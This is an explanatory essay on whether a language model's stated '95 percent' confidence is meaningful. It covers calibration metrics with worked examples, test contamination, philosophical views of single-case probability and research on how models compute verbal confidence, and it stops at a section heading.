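# What a Language Model's Stated 95 Percent Confidence Means

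## What it means for a confidence number to be calibrated

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often attach a degree of certainty to their answers. Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. The model answers "1869" and adds: "I am 95 percent sure." That figure is its *stated confidence*, the probability of being correct that a model gives in its output, as a number or in words. (A phrase that signals certainty, such as "certainly" or "probably", is a *confidence marker*.)

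A listener may take a stated confidence of 95 percent as a report of how firmly the speaker holds the answer, or as a claim that about 95 in 100 answers given with that number are right. With a language model, either can be true without the other.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) offers a testable way to treat stated confidence as a report on the model's own state. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if the user asked again. Suppose a model is asked when the Suez Canal opened and answers "1859", the year digging began, in 95 of 100 fresh attempts. Its "95 percent" is an accurate report on the model, even though all 95 of those answers are wrong. Another model might attach "95 percent" to every answer, regardless of how consistent its answers are, and happen to be right 95 percent of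 the time. The number would then match the model's success rate but would be a poor report on its state.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores the match between a model's words and its internal confidence as

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left|\,\text{dec}(s_l) - \text{conf}(s_l)\,\right|$$

where $L$ is the number of sentences in the response, $\text{dec}(s_l)$ is how decisive sentence $l$ sounds to a reader, and $\text{conf}(s_l)$ is how confident the model is in it by some internal measure. Whether the sentence is true does not enter the formula. For someone deciding whether to rely on "1869", truth is the whole point, and most research takes that listener's side: as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, existing work mainly asks whether confidence tracks correctness.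 "Calibration" has that meaning from here on.

### The model, the system and the question

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats, so it produces "95 percent" by the same procedure as "1869". Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then use *post-training* to make it follow instructions and reason. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes the usual stages of post-training as more next-token training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. According to the paper, nobody in this process inspects the model's internal states. This is one reason to be wary of treating the confidence number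 as a report on those states.

The *token probability* of an answer is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to the pieces of text, or tokens, that make up the answer. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Stated confidence is a different quantity, the number the model writes in its reply, and it is the only one of the two that someone reading just the reply can see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

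Four more terms fix what a test counts.

- An *outcome* is whether an answer or forecast turned out right, by a rule that the testers fix in advance.
- A *kind of question* is the group over which they count a success rate, such as medical recall or next-month forecasts.
- A *system* is the model version together with its prompt, settings, tools and method of reading off the answer and the confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar line when it calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system.
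- *Held-out questions* are questions with known outcomes that nobody used to train the model or to adjust its confidence.

### Calibration as a success rate

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed success rate. In symbols:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Of the answers to which the system attaches confidence $c$, a share $c$ should be right, for every value of $c$ the system uses. The standard illustration comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017): of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right.

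The definition concerns groups of answers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose among options and return a probability for each, quotes a vendor's caution that such rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer". (Whether a probability for a single answer means anything further is an old dispute in philosophy.)

*Overconfidence* is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right, when that difference is positive. It is a useful first number, but averages can hide things. A system that claims too much on half its answers and too little on the other half may show no overconfidence at all. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is meant to catch this. Testers sort the answers into $B$ groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, drop the sign, and average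 the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated confidence. The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a system's stated confidence is 99 percent on 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and 91 percent on another 100, all of which are right. If one group covers everything above 90 percent, its accuracy and average confidence are both 95 percent, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that group into the two sets of 100 raises the ECE to 0.09.

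The *Brier score* avoids groups altogether. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. To see how the score behaves, take a system that states the same confidence $c$ on every answer and is right a fraction $p$ of the time. The right answers contribute $(1-c)^2$ each and the wrong ones $c^2$, so the score is

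$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the confidence $c$, and $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c = p$. So a system that states a single number scores best when that number is the true success rate $p$.

Because the penalty is squared, confident errors count heavily. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated guesser. For example, someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. A model that is right 75 percent of the time but always states 99 percent confidence scores about 0.245, a worse result.

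### Two hundred answers at 95 percent

A system that answers 200 questions of one kind, states 95 percent confidence every time, and gets 180 right has a success rate of 90 percent, so it is overconfident by 5 percentage points. All the answers have the same stated confidence, so they form one group and the ECE is 0.05. For the Brier score, each of the 180 right answers contributes $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and each of the 20 wrong answers contributes $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. The total is 18.5, and dividing by 200 gives a score of 0.0925.

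If the system instead states 90 percent for every answer, and the answers stay the same, it is perfectly calibrated, ignoring sampling error in the 200 answers. Its overconfidence and ECE fall to zero, but its Brier score falls only slightly, from 0.0925 to 0.09. The 20 wrong answers have the same confidence number as the other 180, so the listener still can't tell which ones to check.

The system lacks *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the numbers are. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half. A system that gives every answer the same number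 always scores 0.5, which is chance level, whatever its success rate. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out that a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent on every item combines near-zero ECE with chance-level AUROC.

Every row of the table below uses the same 200 answers, 180 of them right, and only the confidence differs. In the last two rows, the system can distinguish 150 more reliable answers (147 right) from 50 less reliable ones (33 right).

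| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all 200 | 5 points | 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.50 |
| 90% on all 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.50 |
| 98% on the 150, 66% on the 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.0708 | 0.83 |
| 99% on the 150, 90% on the 50 | 6.75 points | 0.0675 | 0.0853 | 0.83 |

If the system states confidences of 98 and 66 percent, a listener who double-checks only the 50 lower-confidence answers catches 17 of the 20 errors. If it states 99 and 90 percent instead, the numbers are too high and the ECE is the worst in the table. The listener still catches the same 17 errors because the order of the confidences is unchanged, and AUROC depends only on that order. This badly calibrated system also has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one that states 90 percent for every answer.

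This follows from a standard decomposition of the Brier score, which equals reliability (the squared calibration gap, so lower is better) minus resolution (how far success rates differ between confidence levels) plus uncertainty (the $p(1-p)$ from above). Stating 95 percent every time gives 0.0025 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.0925. Stating 99 and 90 percent gives roughly 0.0145 − 0.0192 + 0.09 = 0.0853, which is lower because the gain in resolution outweighs the worse reliability.

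Choosing between confidence signals by expected calibration error (ECE) alone can favor the less useful one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28 percent right. One signal was the model's confidence in words, converted to probabilities, and another was agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Confidence in words had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the overall success rate, but it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147).

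The system that states 95 percent on everything is a simplification, but real models behave somewhat like it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three models. The stated confidence clustered on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and was below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses. When they then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based on the Brier score, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. In effect, the training moved the model from the first row of the table towards the second.

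The fewer errors a listener can tolerate, the better the model must discriminate between right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 percent error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, within the range they found in published work on factual questions (mostly 0.70 to 0.85). To reduce its error rate to 5 percent by withholding less confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28 percent of them.

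### Why the questions must be held out

All of these scores are computed from questions the model has already answered. A listener cares about the next question, and there are two common ways the scores can overstate how reliable the model's confidence will be on it.

A model can be well calibrated on examples it saw in training but overconfident on new ones. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) showed this in image classifiers. Late in training, a large network put most of its predictions in the top confidence band. It was nearly always right on the training images, so its confidence matched its accuracy and its expected calibration error (ECE) went to zero. On new images it was about as confident but made more mistakes, and its ECE rose to nearly its error rate.

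Language models train on so much text that it often includes published test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7 percent of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, in a single public training corpus. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much such exposure can raise scores. It compared a copy of a model fine-tuned on clean examples with a copy fine-tuned on clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the clean copy averaged 42.5 percent success and the other averaged 53.3 percent. An increase half that large would lift the system in the 200-answer example from 90 to 95 percent right, and its "95 percent" would look perfectly calibrated.

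The other way is that someone has already used the questions to adjust the confidence. Replacing 95 with 90 in the example is a small case of *recalibration*, which means changing stated confidence by a rule fitted to questions with known outcomes. The resulting ECE was certain to be zero because the 90 came from counting those same 200 outcomes. Accuracy on the next 200 questions could differ from 90 percent.

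A more flexible correction rule can make calibration look much better on the items used to fit it than on new ones. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports corrections to the confidence of Laya, a model that picks among options the caller supplies, on 1,065 test items. Before correction, the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over four groups of questions, was 0.143. Isotonic regression, which fits a staircase from confidence to success rate, reduced it to 0.000 on the items used for fitting. On items left out of the fitting, the error was 0.108, or 0.074 on average over ten splits of the data. That average improvement was about half what the fitted items suggested. Dividing the model's raw scores by one fitted number per group, a much less flexible rule, gave nearly the same error on fitted and left-out items (0.074 and 0.073).

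The remedy, as *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) sets out, is to keep three sets of questions separate: training data for the model, recalibration data for the correction, and test data for the final ECE. This is hard with a commercial language model because outsiders rarely know what the training text contained. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) used 751 questions whose answers come from published actuarial tables, searched the models' written reasoning for signs of recalling the tables, and kept only 4,188 of 8,261 responses for the calibration analysis. A keyword search misses any recall that a model does not write down, so some of the remaining responses may also be contaminated. *ConfidenceBench* instead keeps its questions private, which protects them from future training runs but prevents outsiders from checking the quality of individual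 questions.

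## What a probability for a single answer can mean

Success rates describe groups of answers, but the user who asked about the Suez Canal got only one. That answer, "1869", is right, and would have been right even if the model had claimed to be 60 percent sure, or 99.9 percent. A single outcome can refute a stated confidence of 0 or 100 percent, but nothing in between. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, illustrates this with a meteorologist who announces a 0.8 chance of rain and has no reason to be ashamed if the day stays dry.

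Philosophers of probability have mostly given one of two answers to what makes "95 percent" a good or bad thing to say about "1869". Subjectivists think the number expresses the speaker's own opinion, and they judge it by how well it fits the speaker's other opinions. Frequentists think it is an estimate of how often something happens in a group of similar cases.

### The number as a betting rate

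The best-known subjectivist is the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the betting definition that goes back to him. Your probability for an event is $\pi$ if you would regard as fair a bet that returns

$$c\,(A - \pi)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is a stake of either sign. So for someone who is 95 percent sure of "1869", a ticket that pays a dollar if the canal opened in 1869 is worth 95 cents. Because $c$ can be negative, they must be as willing to sell the ticket at that price as to buy it, which removes any reason to exaggerate.

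De Finetti requires such numbers to be *coherent*, meaning that no combination of bets the speaker considers fair can guarantee them a loss. Suppose a speaker is 95 percent sure that the canal opened in 1869 but only 90 percent sure that it opened in the 1860s. They would consider it fair to buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the year was 1869 for 95 cents, and to sell one that pays a dollar if it was any year in the 1860s for 90 cents. Those two trades leave them down 5 cents. If the canal opened in 1869, the payouts cancel. If it opened in another year of the 1860s, the speaker also owes a dollar, and otherwise neither ticket pays. To rule out all such guaranteed losses, the speaker's numbers must obey the ordinary rules of probability.

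De Finetti had a second argument, which *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, describes as leading to the same concept of coherence. It replaces the bets with a quadratic penalty, the same squared difference that the Brier score averages. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some other set has a lower total penalty whatever the truth is. The speaker above, for example, would do better to say 92.5 percent for both claims. The total penalty would fall from 0.0125 to about 0.0113 if the year was 1869, from 0.913 to 0.861 if it was another year in the 1860s, and from 1.7125 to 1.7113 if it was outside the 1860s.

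None of this requires the question to be one of a series. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) explain in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* that de Finetti doubted the idea of a "repeatable event" was clear, because nobody knows enough about the conditions of two trials to call them the same. In his view, coherence justified using probability for single events, without any assumptions about repetition.

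Coherence is a weak requirement. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a coherent person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. A speaker who is 95 percent sure that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 is also coherent, provided the rest of their numbers fit. A listener who learns that the speaker is coherent learns that no bookmaker could sell the speaker a set of bets that is sure to lose money overall, but learns nothing about when the canal opened.

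### The number as a success rate

The logician John Venn gave an early version of the frequency view. As van Fraassen tells it, someone who says snow is 95 percent probable today places the day in a *reference class*, a group of days they regard as similar, and estimates how often it snows in that group. On this account, "95 percent" about the answer "1869" means roughly that the date is well known and that 95 percent of the model's answers about such dates are right.

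John Maynard Keynes, who wrote a treatise on probability as well as his economics, asked how the speaker picks the class, where the estimate comes from, and why numbers produced in this way should obey the rules of probability at all. Van Fraassen thinks the last question is the serious one. Imagine a forecaster in Toronto in December who looks up precipitation in an almanac and finds that one day in five has some. Asked about snow, the forecaster looks out at a cold, overcast sky and says one in three. Each estimate may be correct for its class. But snow is a form of precipitation, so the pair is incoherent. (Which answers to count together is a practical problem for language models too.)

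Frequentists had tried to prevent this with rules for choosing the class. Van Fraassen uses no such rules and instead copies the structure of the betting argument. We can ask whether an opinion is reasonable now and whether later events vindicate it, and an opinion is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it. De Finetti took vindication to mean not losing the bets, while van Fraassen takes it to mean calibration.

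One question can't show calibration, so he imagines adding more cases to which the speaker would give exactly the same numbers. He calls the speaker's opinions *potentially calibrated* if, for any margin of error, there is some set of added cases and some possible state of the world in which the success rates fall within that margin of the speaker's numbers. He proves that opinions are potentially calibrated if and only if they obey the rules of probability.

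Balls in an urn illustrate one half of the proof, because their proportions can match any coherent set of probabilities as closely as you like. The other half uses the fact that proportions add up. In any group of days, the share with precipitation is at least the share with snow. The Toronto forecaster gave snow a probability 2/15 higher than precipitation, so at least one of the two probabilities must differ from the true share by 1/15 or more, however many days we add.

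The frequency view succeeds here in deriving the rules of probability from frequencies alone. But this helps the listener little, because the test requires only that the numbers *could* match the success rates in some possible world, and "95 percent" for 1859 meets that requirement.

### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved a result that sounds like the claim that coherence makes good calibration likely. His argument goes as follows.

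1. Each evening a forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day, using everything learned so far, including whether it rained after the earlier forecasts. All these probabilities come from one coherent set of opinions about how the weather might go.
2. A tester picks the days to count, for example every day with a forecast close to 95 percent. The tester must decide whether a day counts before anyone knows its weather. Otherwise they could count only the dry ones.
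3. For each of these days, take the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. According to the forecaster's own opinions, this difference is zero on average, whatever has happened before. At 95 percent it is +0.05 with probability 0.95 and −0.95 with probability 0.05, which balances.
4. So the running total of the differences has no tendency to drift up or down. Mathematicians call such a total a *martingale*. The standard deviation of the average difference over $n$ days is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

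Write $p_k$ for the share of rainy days among those counted up to day $k$, and $\pi_k$ for the average forecast on them. Dawid's theorem is that, if the number of counted days grows without limit,

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0 \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

A theorem shows that a coherent forecaster who gets feedback must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This certainty is the forecaster's own probability, and the theorem puts no limit on how badly calibrated the forecaster actually is.

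Dawid found this disturbing. Suppose a forecaster has said "95 percent" 200 times, with feedback each time, and been right 180 times. That is more than three standard deviations below the expected 190. If the forecaster now says "95 percent" again, they have already taken the poor record into account, so to be coherent they must attribute it to bad luck. Saying "my considered figure is 95 percent, but given my record I'll make it 90" would mean holding two probabilities for one event on the same information.

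Coherent forecasters can still learn. Dawid's example is a forecaster who starts with no idea of the success rate and treats every trial alike. After $r$ successes in $n$ trials, this forecaster states $(r+1)/(n+2)$, which is 181/202, or about 90 percent, after the same 180 successes in 200 trials. However, the forecaster has to build this learning into the stated probabilities from the start, and can learn only the patterns that their opinions allowed for.

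Dawid doubted that any set of opinions could be open-minded enough to allow for every possible sequence of outcomes, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can, because for any coherent forecaster there is a possible pattern of weather on which the forecaster is miscalibrated. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, gives a simple example in which it snows exactly on those days when the stated probability of snow is below one half. He also shows that, in a topological sense, the sequences on which a given forecaster fails are typical and those on which they succeed are rare. This makes the certainty in Dawid's theorem look odd, but I wouldn't read it as showing that failure is likely, because "typical" here describes the space of possible sequences, and real weather doesn't react to forecasts.

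Suppose one coherent forecaster says 95 percent every day and another says 60 percent about the same days. Both are certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, but at least one of them is wrong. Because they are equally certain, a listener can't use their certainty to choose between them. The same applies when a language model adds "and my confidence is well calibrated" to its answer. The model's assurance is even weaker, because nothing guarantees that its numbers are coherent.

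### Objections to calibration as a test

If the speaker's assurance doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, we can instead count how often the speaker's answers are correct. Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), raised three objections to judging forecasters this way.

His first point is that links between the questions can spoil the test. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a forecaster has no idea which. Asked in advance about 100 tosses, the forecaster sensibly gives each a 50 percent chance of heads. The tosses will then come up either all heads or all tails, and the calibration curve will look terrible even though the forecaster did nothing wrong, because every toss depends on the same unknown fact. Feedback removes the problem, since the first toss reveals the rest, but a language model answering a batch of test questions usually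 gets none. If 200 questions all depend on one conversion factor, a model that is justifiably 95 percent sure of the factor will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

The links can be less visible than that. Dawid reports an argument by J. M. Harrison that someone unsure how good their own estimates are can't treat even unrelated questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, as independent, because the same person is estimating both.

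The second objection, which follows from Dawid's theorem, is that long-run calibration gives coherent forecasters no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because each of them is already sure of being calibrated in the long run. Kadane adds in his comment that, in practice, no finite run of outcomes settles what happens in the limit.

Seidenfeld's third objection is that scoring people on calibration over short runs encourages them to hedge. A forecaster who states the overall frequency of rain every day, whatever the sky looks like, will look well calibrated. The 200 answers in the earlier table show how strong the incentive is. Suppose a speaker really is 98 percent sure of 150 answers and 66 percent sure of the other 50. Saying so gives an expected ECE of about 0.020, because chance will push each group's success rate slightly away from the stated confidence. Saying "90 percent"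 for everything gives about 0.015. Hedging this way never scores worse than stating the real confidences, and often scores better, because when the answers are pooled, extra correct answers in one group can offset a shortfall in the other.

In *The calibration question* (1984), Frank Lad makes the more basic objection that a limiting frequency has no relevance to the probability of any particular event. He treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and shows that in this sense every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. A subjectivist with a bad record may reasonably attribute some of it to luck, but has to weigh that against the suspicion that they didn't know enough.

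### Honest scores and the listener's side

The standard answer to hedging is to use a better score. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if speakers expect their best score only from stating the probability they hold. BSPS's *Accuracy and Calibration* gives the example of someone who holds a probability of 70 percent and so expects any other number to be less accurate. The Brier score is strictly proper, for the same reason that a system stating a single number scores best when that number is its true success rate. So the speaker with 150 stronger and 50 weaker answers expects a worse Brier score from hedging at 90 percent than from stating the probabilities they hold.

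This answers the third objection, and it works on one answer at a time, without groups. But a proper score only rewards speakers for stating what they think, even if their judgment is poor. When a single answer is right, a reckless speaker who said 100 percent still scores better than one who said 95. A proper score also doesn't solve the problem of the two-headed coin, which a tester has to handle by using questions whose answers won't be all right or all wrong together.

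The other objections are much weaker when we consider what the listener needs. Dawid's theorem applies to forecasters judging by their own opinions, which a listener doesn't share. Dawid remarks that the dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use such a system tentatively and change or discard it when its predictions don't match the facts. A language model is in the same position. A listener who hears "95 percent" can read it as 90 because the model's record supports 90, without being incoherent, just as someone can subtract two degrees from the reading of a thermometer that reads high.

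Lad is right that the other 199 answers don't affect when the canal opened, but they are evidence of how reliable the source is, and a listener who can't check the date has to rely on the source.

Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, calls a set of predictions calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. If that holds within each set of cases with the same stakes, a decision-maker can work out in advance how well a policy will do in total. In his example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3, so it is better to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent. With calibrated forecasts, the total loss from this policy equals the total the forecasts imply.

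The same arithmetic applies to relying on a model. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals any error, while acting on a wrong answer wastes 15 minutes. If 95 percent of 200 answers are right, relying on them all wastes about 150 minutes and checking them all takes 200, so relying is better. If only 180 are right, relying wastes 300 minutes, and a listener who took the stated 95 percent at face value loses 100 minutes by not checking.

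Höltgen points out that this holds even in a deterministic world with no "real" probabilities. It therefore applies to the canal's opening date, which has been a settled fact since the nineteenth century. The listener needs only a number that predicts how many answers will be wrong, even if no date has a 95 percent chance of being the right one.

### Does the model have a degree of belief?

The betting view assumes a speaker with opinions. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether a language model is one. They call a degree of belief a *credence*, as philosophers do, and defend three claims.

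Their first claim is that researchers who write that a model is 75 percent confident of something generally mean it literally. The phrase can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence about films and logic as well as about which word comes next. Many of them also seem to mean more than a useful number that engineers have extracted from the model. They say that they want models to be honest about their internal states, and they worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if they think the model has internal states to be honest about.

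The second claim is that models may well have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street set aside what models say about themselves, since models are trained to reproduce the way people talk. A better argument would be that credences best explain some ability, such as navigating a simulated environment and then describing it, but statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. That shows the model carries information about truth, but not that it has anything like beliefs, let alone degrees of belief.

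Their third claim is that even if models have credences, the current methods may fail to measure them. They consider three.

- *Asking the model.* A model picks its words partly at random, so the number it reports is one of several that it could have reported.
- *Asking repeatedly and counting the answers.* The count depends on settings that the user chooses. One of them, *temperature*, controls how strongly the model favors its likeliest tokens. If there are two possible answers with probabilities of 95 and 5 percent at temperature 1, halving the temperature makes them 99.7 and 0.3 percent, and doubling it makes them about 81 and 19. Keeling and Street allow that the setting used in training may be a natural choice, but find no account of why the resulting frequencies should match a credence.
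- *Reading token probabilities.* Probabilities attach to words, and credences to claims. One can add up "yes", "sure" and other synonyms, but it is unclear how to combine a 70 percent probability for "yes" with a 12 percent probability for "probably". Rewording the question changes the figures too.

The objection to asking the model seems the least damaging, because people's reports of their own confidence also vary, and averaging many reports would remove much of the noise. The objection that no account connects the measurements to a belief is harder to answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a model's words have no literal meaning because meaning requires certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model that outputs "I am 95 percent sure" hasn't made a claim.

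A listener doesn't have to settle any of this. A stated 95 percent has no operational meaning without a check, in the sense that until someone compares such statements with outcomes, a listener can't use the number to judge how often to expect an error or when checking is worth the trouble. The same sentence can come from a system that is right 95 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time. A listener may have a fair guess from the record of similar systems, but the evidence for that guess is the record, not the sentence. Once someone has made the comparison for the system in question, the listener can act on the result even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the words mean nothing. The comparison can't show whether they are right, because a model whose "95 percent" answers are correct 95 percent of the time may be reporting a degree of belief, or it may have learned to talk like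 someone who has one.

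## How a language model produces its confidence number

Suppose a user types, "When did the Suez Canal open? Give your confidence as a percentage." The model splits this text into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then updates these activations. Each layer updates a token's activations using only those of that token and earlier ones. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token.

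When the model writes "95", it can use anything it computed while processing the question and writing the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether it uses anything related to the answer being right, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026.

### Token probability, agreement and the written number

A model's confidence figure can come from the token probability of its answer, the agreement among its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, or the number it writes.

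Token probability works best as a measure of confidence when the whole answer is one token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so the probability of "B" was the probability of the entire answer. Their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

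Even in this favorable format, the same probability can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93 percent of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 percent of answers with a similar probability.

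Open-ended questions pose a further problem because a token probability applies to a particular wording, and one answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model would reply "1869" with probability 0.50, "It opened in 1869" with 0.30, "In November 1869" with 0.15 and "1859" with 0.05. The probability that it names the right year is 0.95, but no single reply has a probability above 0.50. A long sentence can also have a very low probability even when it is certainly true, because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together. If a reply has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.95 given the ones before it, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.36.

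One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree in meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 replies to each question and group those that give the same answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. Even a few replies can be informative. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement suggests that the model was guessing, which would have been hard to tell from a single reply.

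Agreement still measures what the model tends to output, which can differ from what is true, as with the model that kept answering "1859". Only training could link how often the model would give an answer to how likely that answer is to be right.

The written number is the cheapest of the three, but it can also be the least informative. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. It got 57 percent right, but stated near-maximum confidence on 98 percent of them. The AUROC of the written number was 0.554, barely above chance. The spread of the model's probabilities over the first token of its reply did much better, at 0.701, even though it came from the same run. (Cacioli also gives 0.999 for ten repeated answers, but that score counts how many of the ten were correct, so it requires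 the answer key. Agreement alone would score lower.)

### A confidence signal formed after the answer

A model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might form an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. Activations depend only on earlier text, and the line break comes before the instructions, so the activations there can't be a response to the request for a rating.

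The researchers then tried *steering*, which means editing activations while the model runs. They computed the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added it at one position. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, but steering one token later had no effect. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and moves to the colon in later layers.

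To test whether the line break holds only a copy of the answer, which the model rates later, the researchers took the line-break activations from a question with a low rating and put them into a run on a question with a high one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar ratings produced no such shift. In another experiment, blocking the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21 percent.

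The signal also contains information beyond token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. Editing the position just before the answer, which determines the answer's first token, did not change the rating.

This is good evidence that the rating depends on an assessment of the answer that the model makes without being asked, but it doesn't show that the assessment is accurate. Gemma's ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, slightly worse than the AUROC of 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. The effects were partial, and Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route rather than the only one. They found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step before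 answering, most of the tests gave similar results, but disrupting the line break alone had little effect, probably because the reasoning text held other copies of the signal.

### Accuracy and written confidence inside the model

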